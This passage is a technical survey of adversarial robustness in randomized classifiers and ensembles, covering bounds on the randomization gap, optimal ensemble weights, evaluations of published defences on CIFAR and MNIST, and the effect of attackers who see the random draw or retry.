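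R(f, ε) ≤ 2 R(h, ε).

The lowest deterministic risk D is therefore at most twice the lowest randomized risk, so the gap between them is at most D/2. A classifier that always predicts the most common label has a risk of at most 1 − 1/K, so D is below 1 and the gap is below 1/2.

A similar factor of two appears in PAC-Bayes theory, which studies weighted votes among classifiers. According to *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015), it is well known that, without an attacker, the vote has at most twice the expected risk of one voter drawn at random. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) proves a two-class version in which the attacker picks the worst of several randomly sampled perturbations.

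For K classes, the randomization gap is at most 1/2 − 1/K, and the basis vectors attain this bound. For finite data, the bound follows from Hochbaum's rounding method, described in *Bilu-Linial Stability, Certified Algorithms and the Independent Set Problem* (Angelidakis, Awasthi and colleagues, 2018). That paper is about packings in graphs and does not mention classifiers, so the application to the randomization gap is original.

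The method starts from the linear program with only the pairwise constraints, which always has an optimal solution where every q_v is 0, 1/2 or 1. It keeps every point with value 1, picks one of the K labels at random, and keeps the points with value 1/2 that have that label. No two kept points conflict, because points with the same label never do, and a point with value 1 cannot conflict with one of value 1/2. Each point with value 1/2 is kept with probability 1/K, so the expected loss is at most 1/2 − 1/K. Larger conflicts can only lower the randomized optimum, so the same bound applies to the gap.

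The same rounding implies that the best deterministic success is at least 2/K times the best randomized success. *Recoverable Values for Independent Sets* (2011) gives the corresponding result for graphs with k colours, where the rounding yields a packing with at least 2/k of the optimal size.

A rule with a random threshold extends the limit to continuous data. The rule draws a threshold s uniformly between 1/2 and 1 and a default label j uniformly from the K labels. It outputs the label whose probability under h is above s, if there is one, and j otherwise. For each fixed s and j, this classifier is deterministic. It protects a data point whenever q > s. It also protects a point with label j whenever q ≥ 1 − s, because no other label can then have a probability above s.

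Averaged over s and j, the probability that a point is safe is at least

- 2q/K if q ≤ 1/2, and
- (2q − 1) + (2 − 2q)/K if q > 1/2.

In both cases it falls short of q by at most (1 − 2/K) times the smaller of q and 1 − q, and therefore by at most 1/2 − 1/K. Some fixed s and j do at least as well as the average. With two classes the shortfall is zero, and the rule reduces to the threshold classifiers from the two-class proof. With three classes the bound is 1/6, which is the gap of the equilateral triangle, and with ten it is 0.4.

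### How hard it is to find the gap

Known algorithms can test for both of the theorem's structures in polynomial time. Computing the gap is harder. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, given a hypergraph, its masses and a number g, deciding whether the gap is at least g is co-NP-complete.

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a packing whose mass exceeds the fractional optimum minus g. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. The fractional optimum is easy to compute from the hypergraph, so a fast way to test the size of the gap would also solve set packing, which is NP-hard. (The published proof rounds the target for the packing's mass down to a multiple of a common denominator, which goes wrong if the target is already such a multiple. Using the next lower multiple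 repairs it.)

This theorem is about gaps of at least a given size, so it leaves open how hard it is to tell whether the gap is positive. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conjecture that no necessary and sufficient condition for a positive gap can be checked in polynomial time unless P = NP.

If the input may be any hypergraph, as in their theorem, the conjecture follows from the NP-completeness of a classical puzzle, by another original argument. The puzzle has 3k elements and 3k triples of elements, with each element in exactly three triples, and asks whether some k of the triples cover every element exactly once. Each triple becomes a data point with its own class and equal mass, and the three triples that contain a given element form a conflict. Setting every q_v to 1/3 satisfies the constraints and gives a total of k. This is the maximum, because adding the constraints for all 3k elements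 counts each q_v three times. Some packing has k points exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so the gap is zero in exactly those cases.

The conjecture remains open for actual data points because the ε-balls of a given norm may be unable to produce the hypergraph that the puzzle requires. Nobody has yet fully described which continuous distributions have a positive gap, either. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues suggest using infinite linear programs for data with infinitely many separate points, and optimal transport for general distributions.

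## Restricted families of classifiers and trained ensembles

Thresholding a two-class randomized classifier gives a deterministic alternative, but this alternative may lie outside the family of classifiers the designer can use. For a coin flip between two linear rules, it may have a wedge-shaped decision region. For a random draw among five networks of a fixed size, it is a weighted vote that usually requires running all five. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) therefore also study the narrower question of when a random draw from a given family of deterministic classifiers has a lower adversarial risk than every classifier in the family.

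### The matching penny gap

A mixture draws a classifier from the family for each query. At a given labelled data point, a member of the family is vulnerable if it errs somewhere in the ε-ball around that point, and v is the total probability of the vulnerable members. An attacker who doesn't know which classifier was drawn must choose a single perturbation, which fools only the members that err at the perturbed point. If s is the largest total probability of members that one perturbation can fool, the matching penny gap at the data point is v − s.

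For example, suppose a mixture uses two classifiers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the attacker can fool either one but not both with the same perturbation. Then v = 1, s = 0.7 and the gap is 0.3. As in the game of matching pennies, the attacker has to guess which classifier will be used. If some perturbation fools both classifiers, s is also 1 and the gap is zero.

The gap leads directly to a formula for the risk of a mixture. At any x′ in the ball, the mixture's error probability is the total probability of the members that err at x′, so its loss under attack is s. A single member's loss under attack is 1 if it is vulnerable and 0 otherwise, so the average loss of the members is v. Averaging over the data gives

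risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − expected matching penny gap.

The formula holds for any number of classes. In the triangle example, the classifiers f and g each have an adversarial risk of 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives a gap of 1/2 at every corner, so the adversarial risk falls to 1/2.

It follows that a mixture beats every classifier in the family exactly when

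expected gap > average risk of the members − lowest risk in the family.

If two members both have the lowest risk, randomizing between them beats either one whenever the expected gap is positive. If one is worse by δ, choosing each with probability 1/2 beats the better one only when the expected gap exceeds δ/2, so mixing a good classifier with a much worse one rarely helps.

Classifiers that each have high adversarial risk can form a mixture with low risk. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues take one data point of class 1 and all the linear classifiers whose boundaries touch its ε-ball at a single point, which they misclassify. Each classifier has an adversarial risk of 1, but only one perturbation causes it to err, and that perturbation is different for each classifier. A mixture that chooses the direction of the boundary uniformly at random therefore has a risk of 0. The classifier that always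 predicts 1 also has a risk of 0, so the mixture has an advantage only because the family excludes that classifier.

### Two lines and four points

The earlier four-point example shows how the formula works with numbers. Let ε = 1, and let f and g be the linear classifiers that answer 1 at an input (a, b) where

f: 0.8a + 0.6b + 0.45 > 0,

g: −0.8a + 0.6b + 0.45 > 0.

Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the left side of each inequality is the signed distance from the boundary, positive on the class 1 side. A class 1 point is safe if this number is above 1, and a class 0 point is safe if it is below −1. The last three columns are for choosing between f and g with a fair coin.

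| Data point | Class | Mass | Distance, f | Distance, g | v | s | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | 0 | 1/6 | −1.05 | 3.27 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (2.7, 1.1) | 0 | 1/6 | 3.27 | −1.05 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (0, −2) | 0 | 1/6 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

At the lowest point, the attacker can cross either boundary but can't fool both classifiers at once, because that would require reaching a place where b is above −0.75, which is more than 1.25 away. Each classifier has a risk of 1/3. For the equal mixture, the expected gap is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, so the risk is 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4. With probability α on f, the risk is 1/3 − min(α, 1 − α)/6, so any mixture that gives both classifiers positive probability has a lower risk than either one alone.

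As mentioned earlier, no other linear classifier has a risk below 1/3 either. To see why, let (w₁, w₂) be the direction of length 1 that is perpendicular to a classifier's boundary and points to its class 1 side. For the classifier to protect two points of different classes, they must be more than 2 apart in that direction. There are three pairs of class 0 points that it might try to protect along with the class 1 point:

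- Protecting (0, −2) requires 3w₂ > 2, so w₂ is above 2/3 and w₁ is below 0.746. Protecting (−2.7, 1.1) requires 2.7w₁ − 0.1w₂ > 2, but with those values the left side is below 1.95.
- The same calculation with the sign of w₁ reversed rules out (0, −2) together with (2.7, 1.1).
- Protecting both upper points would put their midpoint, (0, 1.1), more than 2 away from (0, 1) in the chosen direction. The actual distance is 0.1.

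A linear classifier that protects the class 1 point therefore protects at most one class 0 point, so its risk is at least 1/3. One that does not protect the class 1 point has a risk of at least 1/2.

### Families in which mixing cannot help

If the expected gap is zero, the mixture's risk is the average of its members' risks, so the best member does at least as well as the mixture. This happens when the regions where the members output 1 are nested, as with linear classifiers that have parallel boundaries and output 1 on the same side. Randomizing the position of such a boundary therefore never improves on the best fixed position, whatever the data. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give the more general example of a region and all its enlargements, each by a fixed distance.

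Mixing can also fail to help when the gap is positive. For two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that no finite mixture beats the whole family if the family's label 1 regions are closed under union and intersection, meaning that the union and intersection of any two of these regions are also label 1 regions in the family.

The reason is that a weighted vote can be written with unions and intersections alone. Suppose three members have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and label 1 regions A, B and C, and the vote answers 1 when the total weight for 1 exceeds 0.6. The first member then needs the support of at least one other, so the vote answers 1 on

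(A ∩ B) ∪ (A ∩ C).

A closed family contains this region and all the other votes (again leaving aside the threshold 1), so by the thresholding theorem one of its members is at least as good as the mixture.

Half-planes are not closed under intersection, since two of them can intersect in a wedge. Neural networks with rectified linear units, whose outputs are piecewise linear functions, are closed under both union and intersection if their size is unlimited. If two networks predict class 1 where their outputs g₁ and g₂ are positive, the union of the two regions is where max(g₁, g₂) is positive, and the intersection is where min(g₁, g₂) is positive. A larger network of the same type can compute either function. So for two classes, every finite mixture of such networks can be matched or beaten in adversarial risk by a deterministic network of the same type, but that network may exceed a fixed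 limit on size. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues leave open how much more complex a family has to become to include its threshold classifiers.

### Which weights are best

Dbouk and Shanbhag work out the best weights for small ensembles in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their results hold for any number of classes and any closed and bounded set of perturbations. Let two members have adversarial risks η₁ and η₂, and let P be the probability of a data point where the attacker can fool either member but not both with one perturbation. If the ensemble uses the first member with probability α, its risk is

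αη₁ + (1 − α)η₂ − P min(α, 1 − α).

As a function of α, this consists of two straight pieces that meet at α = 1/2, so its minimum is at 0, 1/2 or 1. Equal mixing gives (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2, which is below both η₁ and η₂ exactly when

P > |η₁ − η₂|.

If this condition holds, equal mixing is the only optimal choice. Otherwise, using the better member alone is optimal. No other weights can be uniquely optimal, including a somewhat larger weight on a somewhat better member. P cannot exceed the smaller risk, because the attacker must be able to fool both members at such a point. Mixing therefore never helps if one member's risk is at least twice the other's.

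With three members, it is enough to try ten sets of weights: one member alone, two members at 1/2 each, all three at 1/3, or one at 1/2 and the others at 1/4. For larger ensembles, Dbouk and Shanbhag use an iterative method that approaches the best weights if there is an exact attack on the ensemble.

They also prove limits for M members with risks η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M. Whatever the weights,

min (η_k / k) ≤ risk of the ensemble ≤ η_M, with the minimum over k from 1 to M.

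The upper limit mentioned earlier follows from the formula for the gap, and the lower limit has a short proof. At each data point, the attacker can at least fool the vulnerable member with the largest weight, so the loss is at least that weight. Let c be the minimum of η_k / k, and let N(t) be the number of members whose weight exceeds t. The most vulnerable of these N(t) members has a risk of at least c N(t), so the loss exceeds t with at least that probability. Integrating over t gives a risk of at least c times the integral of N(t), which equals the sum of the weights. The weights sum to 1, so the risk is at least c.

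The tangent lines around a single data point reach this limit. Each has a risk of 1, and drawing one uniformly from any M of them gives a risk of 1/M.

For risks of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.99, the three ratios are 0.5/1 = 0.5, 0.6/2 = 0.3 and 0.99/3 = 0.33. No mixture of the three members can have a risk below 0.3, and if any mixture reaches 0.3, an equal mixture of the first two does too. As a rule of thumb for training, Dbouk and Shanbhag suggest keeping the risk of member m + 1 to at most (1 + 1/m) times the risk of member m.

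### The boosted mixture of 2020

Pinot and colleagues tested their boosted mixture on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of images. They adapted projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that alters an image in small steps to raise the loss, to the mixture. They reported an accuracy of 0.55 under this attack, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, the mixture reached 0.53, an improvement of 0.18 over adversarial training.

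These figures depend on how close the attack comes to the worst perturbation, which is hard to find for a mixture. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019), Perdomo and Singer had already shown that attacking the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. They also proved that finding an optimal attack is in general NP-hard when the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data, even for linear binary classifiers.

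In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag ask whether the reported gains are real. They prove that PGD may fail to find a successful perturbation against an ensemble of linear classifiers even when one exists. With a stronger attack, they found the ensembles much less robust than Pinot and colleagues had reported. In their later paper, they describe the 2020 defence as compromised "by large margins" and say that Zhang and colleagues broke it independently in the same year. According to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, the 2022 work also showed that the training algorithm of Meunier and colleagues is inadequate.

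The theory of two-member ensembles helps explain the failure. The second member received only ordinary training, and Dbouk and Shanbhag treat its adversarial risk as 1, so the two members are very unequal. They also report that Pinot and colleagues tried a range of weights and claimed that 0.9 and 0.1 were the unique optimum. Such weights can help against a penalized attacker, but they can never be the unique optimum for adversarial risk.

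Combining these figures gives a rough check on the reported accuracy. Suppose the first member is as robust as the adversarially trained network, so that its risk is at least 0.58, and the second member has a risk of 1. On the 58% of images where the attacker can fool the first member, the mixture errs with probability at least 0.9. On the rest it errs with probability at least 0.1, since the attacker can always fool the second member. The total is at least

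0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1 = 0.564,

so the true accuracy under attack is at most about 0.44. Even with the best weights it could not exceed 0.5. If these assumptions are right, the attack behind the figure of 0.55 must have missed many errors.

### Later ensembles

In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag propose another method for training randomized ensembles, BARRE. It starts with an adversarially trained network and adds members one at a time. Each new member starts as a copy of the previous one and then trains on attacks against the whole current ensemble, including itself, while the method keeps adjusting the weights. Because the attacks also target the new member, it does not become as fragile as the second member of the 2020 mixture.

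They compare BARRE with a single adversarially trained network and with a randomized ensemble of networks, each adversarially trained independently from a different random start. The table gives accuracy in percent under their 2022 attack, which can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 (about 0.031). The ResNet-18 ensembles have four members and the others have five.

| Network | Dataset | Single network | Independent members | BARRE |
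|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 41.99 | 45.77 | 47.35 |
| MobileNetV1 | CIFAR-10 | 46.22 | 49.57 | 49.91 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 48.72 | 51.43 | 52.13 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 17.69 | 19.65 | 21.11 |
| MobileNetV1 | CIFAR-100 | 23.45 | 25.74 | 27.53 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 24.15 | 26.73 | 26.93 |

BARRE gains between 2.8 and 5.4 points over a single network, and much of the improvement comes from simply drawing among independently trained networks. These gains are small compared with the theoretical limit. If the four independent ResNet-18 networks have about the same risk on CIFAR-10, the measured expected gap is only about 0.027, whereas four members with a risk of 0.513 each could in principle have a gap of 0.385 and an accuracy of 87%. Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute the difficulty to transferability, meaning that a perturbation that fools one network often fools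 the others.

Some randomized ensembles are more accurate under attack when a member is left out. Dbouk and Shanbhag also drew at random from five MobileNetV1 networks that another method, MRBoost, had trained for a deterministic ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the best sampling probabilities they found were 1/4 for each of the first four networks and 0 for the fifth. These gave an accuracy under attack of 48.91%, compared with 48.05% when all five networks were equally likely to be drawn.

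Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, define two properties that an attack on a mixture should have and find that existing attacks lack at least one of them. The accuracies in the table come from an attack published in 2022, so they may be too high as well.

### From measured accuracy to optimal risk

A successful attack proves an error, which can be confirmed by running the classifier on the altered image, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, since a better attack might succeed. Leaving sampling error aside, the measured error rate is therefore at most the classifier's true adversarial risk. The optimal risk is also at most that true risk, because the trained classifier is only one candidate. Either could be larger, so the measured error rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the optimal risk. A proof that the classifier resists every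 permitted perturbation on some share of the data would give an upper bound on the optimal risk.

Dbouk and Shanbhag say that they can compute the adversarial risk of an ensemble exactly. This is true of the average over the random draw, because they can include every member of a finite ensemble instead of sampling, but they still have to find the worst perturbation. A comparison between a mixture and a single network is therefore fair only if the attack comes about equally close to the worst case for both, and the history of the 2020 mixture gives some reason to doubt that it does.

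Even an exact measurement of these networks would leave the randomization gap unknown. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the two-class theorem does not rule out a gap, but a mixture that beats one small network may owe its advantage to the limit on the network's size. The comparison with deterministic ensembles fits this explanation. With four members on CIFAR-10, BARRE and a deterministic MRBoost ensemble have nearly the same accuracy under attack:

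| Network | BARRE, one member per query | MRBoost, all four members |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 46.44 | 46.34 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.38 | 49.36 |
| ResNet-18 | 52.13 | 52.15 |

The randomized ensemble needs a quarter as much computation per query as the deterministic one, but the deterministic one is 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images. When computing power is limited, needing less computation is a good reason to randomize, even if the best deterministic classifier of unlimited size would be just as robust.

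## Attackers who see the random draw or can try again

The advantage of randomized classifiers depends on the attacker choosing one perturbation before the random draw. If the attacker sees the draw first, the advantage disappears. If the attacker can try again and needs to succeed only once, the advantage shrinks with every attempt and can become a disadvantage.

### Two orders of averaging

Suppose a classifier draws r at random and then answers with the deterministic classifier f_r. E_r is the average over draws, and each supremum is over all x′ within ε of x.

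| | Attacker commits before the draw | Attacker sees the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | E[ sup E_r 1{f_r(x′) ≠ y} ] | E[ E_r sup 1{f_r(x′) ≠ y} ] |
| Attacker's choice | One x′ for all draws | A different x′ for each draw |
| Lower limit | Lowest randomized risk | Lowest deterministic risk |

The right-hand risk is the average of R(f_r, ε) over the draws, so it can't be below the lowest deterministic risk. It differs from the left-hand risk by the expected matching penny gap, which is how much the defender loses if the attacker sees the draw.

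When the attacker commits first, the risk depends only on the probability of each label at each point. When the attacker sees the draw, it also matters how the program produces those probabilities. In the triangle, the optimal randomized classifier tosses a fair coin between two labels in each overlap, and there are several ways to implement this:

- One coin chooses between the classifiers f and g described earlier. Both have a risk of 1, so the risk is 1 if the attacker sees the coin.
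- Each overlap has its own coin. One corner wins both of its overlaps with probability 3/4, and otherwise none does, so the risk is 3/4.
- The program puts the three labels in a random order and answers in each overlap with whichever label comes first. The corner with the top label is always safe, so the risk is 2/3, the lowest for a deterministic classifier.

All three have a risk of 1/2 if the attacker doesn't see the draw.

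With two classes, the designer can avoid the loss completely by drawing a threshold t and answering with the threshold classifier h_t. The best attack is the same for every t, so seeing t does not help the attacker. In the earlier four-point example, flipping a coin to choose between the two linear classifiers gives a risk of 1/4, which rises to 1/3 if the attacker sees the result. The designer can instead flip a coin to choose between two voting rules, one that answers 1 if at least one of the classifiers does and one that answers 1 only if both do. This gives the same label probabilities, but the risk is 1/4 whether or not the attacker sees the result.

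### What a leaked draw costs in practice

Programs usually generate their random numbers from a seed, so an attacker who learns the seed can reproduce every draw. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured how this affects a defence that adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a type of image generator trained to remove noise), and then labels the result with an ordinary classifier. The version they tested draws random numbers both when adding noise and when removing it.

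| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| The model, but none of the noise | 47.27% |
| Also the noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Also the noise used during removal, but not at the start | 35.25% |
| All of the noise | 16.80% |

Secrecy is worth about 30 percentage points here, if the attacks in the first and last rows come equally close to the worst case.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found a similar drop. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 71.9% under an ordinary gradient attack and 59.3% under one that averages its gradients over many draws. It fell to 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same fixed noise. On ImageNet, a larger image collection, the figures were 63.7%, 59.0% and 29.5%.

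The two papers interpret the drop differently. Liu and Wei regard only the last figure as genuine robustness and attribute most of the rest to gradient masking, which makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Gradient masking explains why averaging the gradients lowers the accuracy from 71.9% to 59.3%, but it is a less convincing explanation for the remaining 35.6 points. Liu and Wei note that the direction of the averaged attack is very different from that of the best attack on the draw used in the test. But an attacker who doesn't know the draw has to attack the average, so even a perfect attack would show some difference.

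Liu and colleagues argue that randomness offers real protection. They had an attacker target 128 known sets of noise at once. The classifier's loss rose much less than under an attack on a single known set, which suggests that no single perturbation works against every draw. However, they used a simple one-step attack on 128 images and measured the loss, not the error rate. Nobody yet knows how much of the 35.6 points would remain under the best possible attack on the average over draws.

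### When the attacker can try again

Now suppose the classifier makes a fresh draw for every query, and the attacker has N attempts and needs only one error. Let q again be the lowest probability of the correct label in the ball around a data point. The attacker can submit the worst point every time, so the classifier is correct on all N attempts with probability q^N. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer to the same point each time, so its robust accuracy doesn't depend on N.

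In the triangle, the fair coins give a survival rate of (1/2)^N, compared with 1/3 for the best deterministic classifier. The randomized classifier does better at N = 1, with a rate of 1/2, but worse at N = 2, with 1/4.

The same comparison works for K equally likely classes with one data point each, if every two balls meet but no three do. The randomized classifier's survival rate is (1/2)^N and the deterministic classifier's is 1/K. The deterministic classifier has the higher rate once 2^N exceeds K, which first happens when N is the smallest whole number above log₂ K.

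| Classes | Deterministic survival | Randomized, last N at which it leads | Randomized, first N at which it trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.5 (N = 1) | 0.25 (N = 2) |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 (N = 1) | 0.125 (N = 3) |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.125 (N = 3) | 0.0625 (N = 4) |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0156 (N = 6) | 0.0078 (N = 7) |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00195 (N = 9) | 0.00098 (N = 10) |

With four classes, the two tie at N = 2.

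Biased coins don't change the result. If one data point has q = a, with a above 1/2, every other q is at most 1 − a, and the survival rates add up to at most

a^N + (K − 1)(1 − a)^N.

This is a convex function of a, so it is largest at either a = 1/2 (the fair coins) or a = 1 (the deterministic classifier). Once the deterministic classifier does better than the fair coins, it is therefore the best of all classifiers that make a fresh draw for each query.

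An original argument shows that, for any data distribution, randomized classifiers can beat the best deterministic survival rate by at most 2^−N. As shown earlier, the deterministic rule that outputs any label with probability above 1/2 protects every data point with q > 1/2. The other points have q ≤ 1/2, so they survive N attempts against the randomized classifier with probability at most 2^−N. After ten attempts, randomness can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the best deterministic survival rate. With two classes, it adds nothing even at N = 1.

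### One attempt or many

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) calls this weakness the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker resubmits the same input and sees only the label. The paper considers settings where queries require few resources and carry little risk, and fooling the classifier brings a high reward.

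In a test of randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10, one version drew new noise for every query and the other reused the same noise. As the number of attack attempts grew, the version with new noise became less accurate than the version with fixed noise, even with the 100 noisy copies per vote that the original method uses.

If fresh noise gives the right label with probability p, a classifier that draws new noise each time labels the input correctly on all N attempts with probability p^N. If it draws the noise once and reuses it, that probability is p, averaged over the draw. Lucas and colleagues state for each input that reused noise does at least as well as fresh noise, but this holds only on average, because a single draw may mislabel a given input every time. The comparison also assumes that the attacker submits the same input to both classifiers, whereas an attacker who knows the reused noise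 could find a more effective input against it.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues reply that they care about expected accuracy, which corresponds to the probability of error or long-run average performance. This is the right measure if the system classifies each input once and every error does about the same harm. If a user can upload a rejected file again and needs only one success, the probability that the classifier withstands all N attempts is more relevant. A limit on attempts can preserve some of the advantage of randomness, which still helps in the ten-class example above when the limit is three.

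An earlier paper, *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), also requires the attacker to submit each sample to the classifier. It points out that a fixed list of adversarial examples has no clear meaning for a randomized classifier, which may mislabel a sample on one draw but not on the next.

### Random numbers fixed in advance

A program that uses the same random numbers for every query is a deterministic classifier, so its adversarial risk can't be below the deterministic minimum. An attacker who doesn't know the numbers still has to guess at first, but can learn from repeated attempts. The table shows the survival rates in the triangle.

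| Classifier | One attempt | Two attempts | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh coin for every query | 1/2 | 1/4 | Approaches 0 |
| f or g, drawn once and kept secret | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random order of labels, drawn once and kept secret | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Best deterministic classifier, known to the attacker | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The attacker can always beat f or g by trying both midpoints next to a corner. The random order does better because every possible order gives an optimal deterministic classifier. More generally, a designer who secretly picks one optimal deterministic classifier and keeps it does at least as well, on average, as one who uses any optimal deterministic classifier the attacker knows. Fixing the random numbers can therefore help or hurt, depending on which deterministic classifiers result.

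Lucas and colleagues argue that fixing the random numbers reduces robustness only slightly. With at least five noisy copies per vote, fixed and fresh smoothing had about the same accuracy under attack, and a second defence behaved almost identically in both versions. But DiffPure, a defence based on a diffusion model, had an accuracy of 67% with fixed noise and 88% with fresh noise, and both figures are probably too high. Liu and Wei cite later evaluations in which DiffPure with fresh noise scored about 46% to 47%, and they measured 23.7% for a similar defence with fixed noise.

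Lucas and colleagues also acknowledge that smoothing loses its certificate of robustness if the attacker knows the fixed noise. The certificate relies on estimating the vote from a random sample of noise. A fixed sample may give a good estimate for most inputs, but the attacker can search the ball for an input where the estimate is bad.

### How many fixed draws are enough

The majority vote described earlier, from *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, fixes its random draws in advance, and the paper proves how many of them are enough. The theorem assumes that the attacker can choose from at most A perturbations of each input, where A is finite. Take a margin γ between 0 and 1/2, and let b(γ) be the share of data points where the attacker can raise the randomized classifier's error probability to 1/2 − γ or more. The vote uses

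t = (100/γ²) log(A/δ)

fixed draws. With probability at least 1 − δ over these draws, the adversarial risk of the vote is at most

δ + b(γ), where b(γ) ≤ 2R(h, ε)/(1 − 2γ).

The proof starts with the data points where every perturbation has an error probability below 1/2 − γ. By a Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sample is likely to stray from its average, the vote is wrong at any given perturbation of such a point with probability at most exp(−2γ²t). Summed over all A perturbations, the probability that the vote is wrong on at least one is at most δ². By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the attacker can fool the vote on at most a fraction δ of these points. The bound counts every point outside this group as an error.

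The proof works with a constant of 1 instead of 100. Even so, t can be very large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an attacker who can change each by up to 8 steps out of 255 has as many as 17^3072 perturbations. For γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the smaller constant requires about 870,000 draws and the published one about 87 million. If the attacker had only 1,000 perturbations, the smaller constant would require about 1,150 draws. The theorem doesn't cover a continuous ball, which contains infinitely many points.

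The bound allows the risk to more than double, although the paper describes the method as preserving the extent of a classifier's robustness. For example, if R(h, ε) and γ are both 0.1, the bound is 0.25 + δ.

This is why the theorem is consistent with a positive randomization gap for three or more classes. A randomized classifier that beats every deterministic one must get part of its success from data points where q is between 0 and 1/2, and the theorem gives no guarantee for these points. In the triangle, every point has q = 1/2, so b(γ) = 1 and the bound is trivial. With an odd number of draws between f and g, the majority always agrees with one of them. Both have a risk of 1, so the vote does too, which is double the original risk of 1/2.

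The paper also tests fixed randomness on CIFAR-10, using an existing defence that puts random filters in the first layer of a network. It trains 11 networks, each with its own fixed filters, and compares their majority vote with a single network's vote over 30 fresh draws of the filters.

| Test | 11 networks with fixed filters | 30 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.03% | 85.80% |
| PGD | 63.02% | 62.49% |
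| One-step gradient attack | 66.00% | 64.52% |
| AutoAttack | 66.96% | 65.91% |

Fixed filters do slightly better in every row, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of fixing them, because it also compares 11 separately trained networks with one. Both classifiers are more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack, a suite of attacks, is usually the harder test. AutoAttack must therefore have missed some errors that PGD found, and the true accuracy under attack may be lower than any of these figures.

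## Optimal risks computed on image datasets

For a given set of labelled images and a radius ε, the linear program over conflicts finds the lowest adversarial risk that any randomized classifier can have on those images. Unlike the measured accuracy of an ensemble, this result does not depend on the networks, their training or the attack used in the test. Dai and colleagues ran the program on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their attacker can move each image by a Euclidean distance of up to ε.

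### Finding the conflicts

The program needs a list of conflicts, and making this list is most of the work. Images with different labels conflict if some sphere of radius ε contains them all. Dai and colleagues compute the radius of the smallest such sphere from the distances between the images, so they never have to search the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR images for a meeting point. Let D be the table of squared distances, and let S be the sum of all entries of its inverse. The sphere through all the images, with its centre in the flat space they span, then has radius

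1 / √(2S).

For an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, S is 3/2 and the radius is 0.577, as before. For an obtuse triangle, a smaller sphere with the longest side as its diameter also contains all three points, so its radius is the one to compare with ε.

The number of conflicts grows very quickly with ε. At ε = 3, the CIFAR-10 training set has about 3 million conflicts of three images and 10 million of four. Dai and colleagues therefore keep only the conflicts of up to m images, with m equal to 2, 3 or 4. Leaving out constraints can only raise the program's maximum success rate, so the result is a lower bound on the optimal risk. It is also the exact optimal risk in a game that is easier for the classifier, because the attacker must give it a list of m labels that includes the correct one.

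For CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, the computation took about 3 minutes with only conflicts between pairs of images, and almost 3 hours when conflicts among three images were included. With conflicts among four, it had not finished after a day. Dai and colleagues therefore give exact optima only for problems with three classes, and bounds for all ten classes.

### Optimal risks beside those of trained networks

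The table gives their optima for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7. The last column is an original calculation, explained below.

| ε | Full training set | 1,000 training images per class | 1,000 test images per class | Randomization gap, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0045 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 | at most 0.002 |
| 2.5 | 0.0260 | 0.0193 | 0.0149 | at most 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.1098 | 0.0877 | 0.0773 | at most 0.037 |
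| 3.5 | 0.2587 | 0.2283 | 0.2181 | at most 0.087 |
| 4 | not computed | 0.4083 | 0.3987 | not computed |

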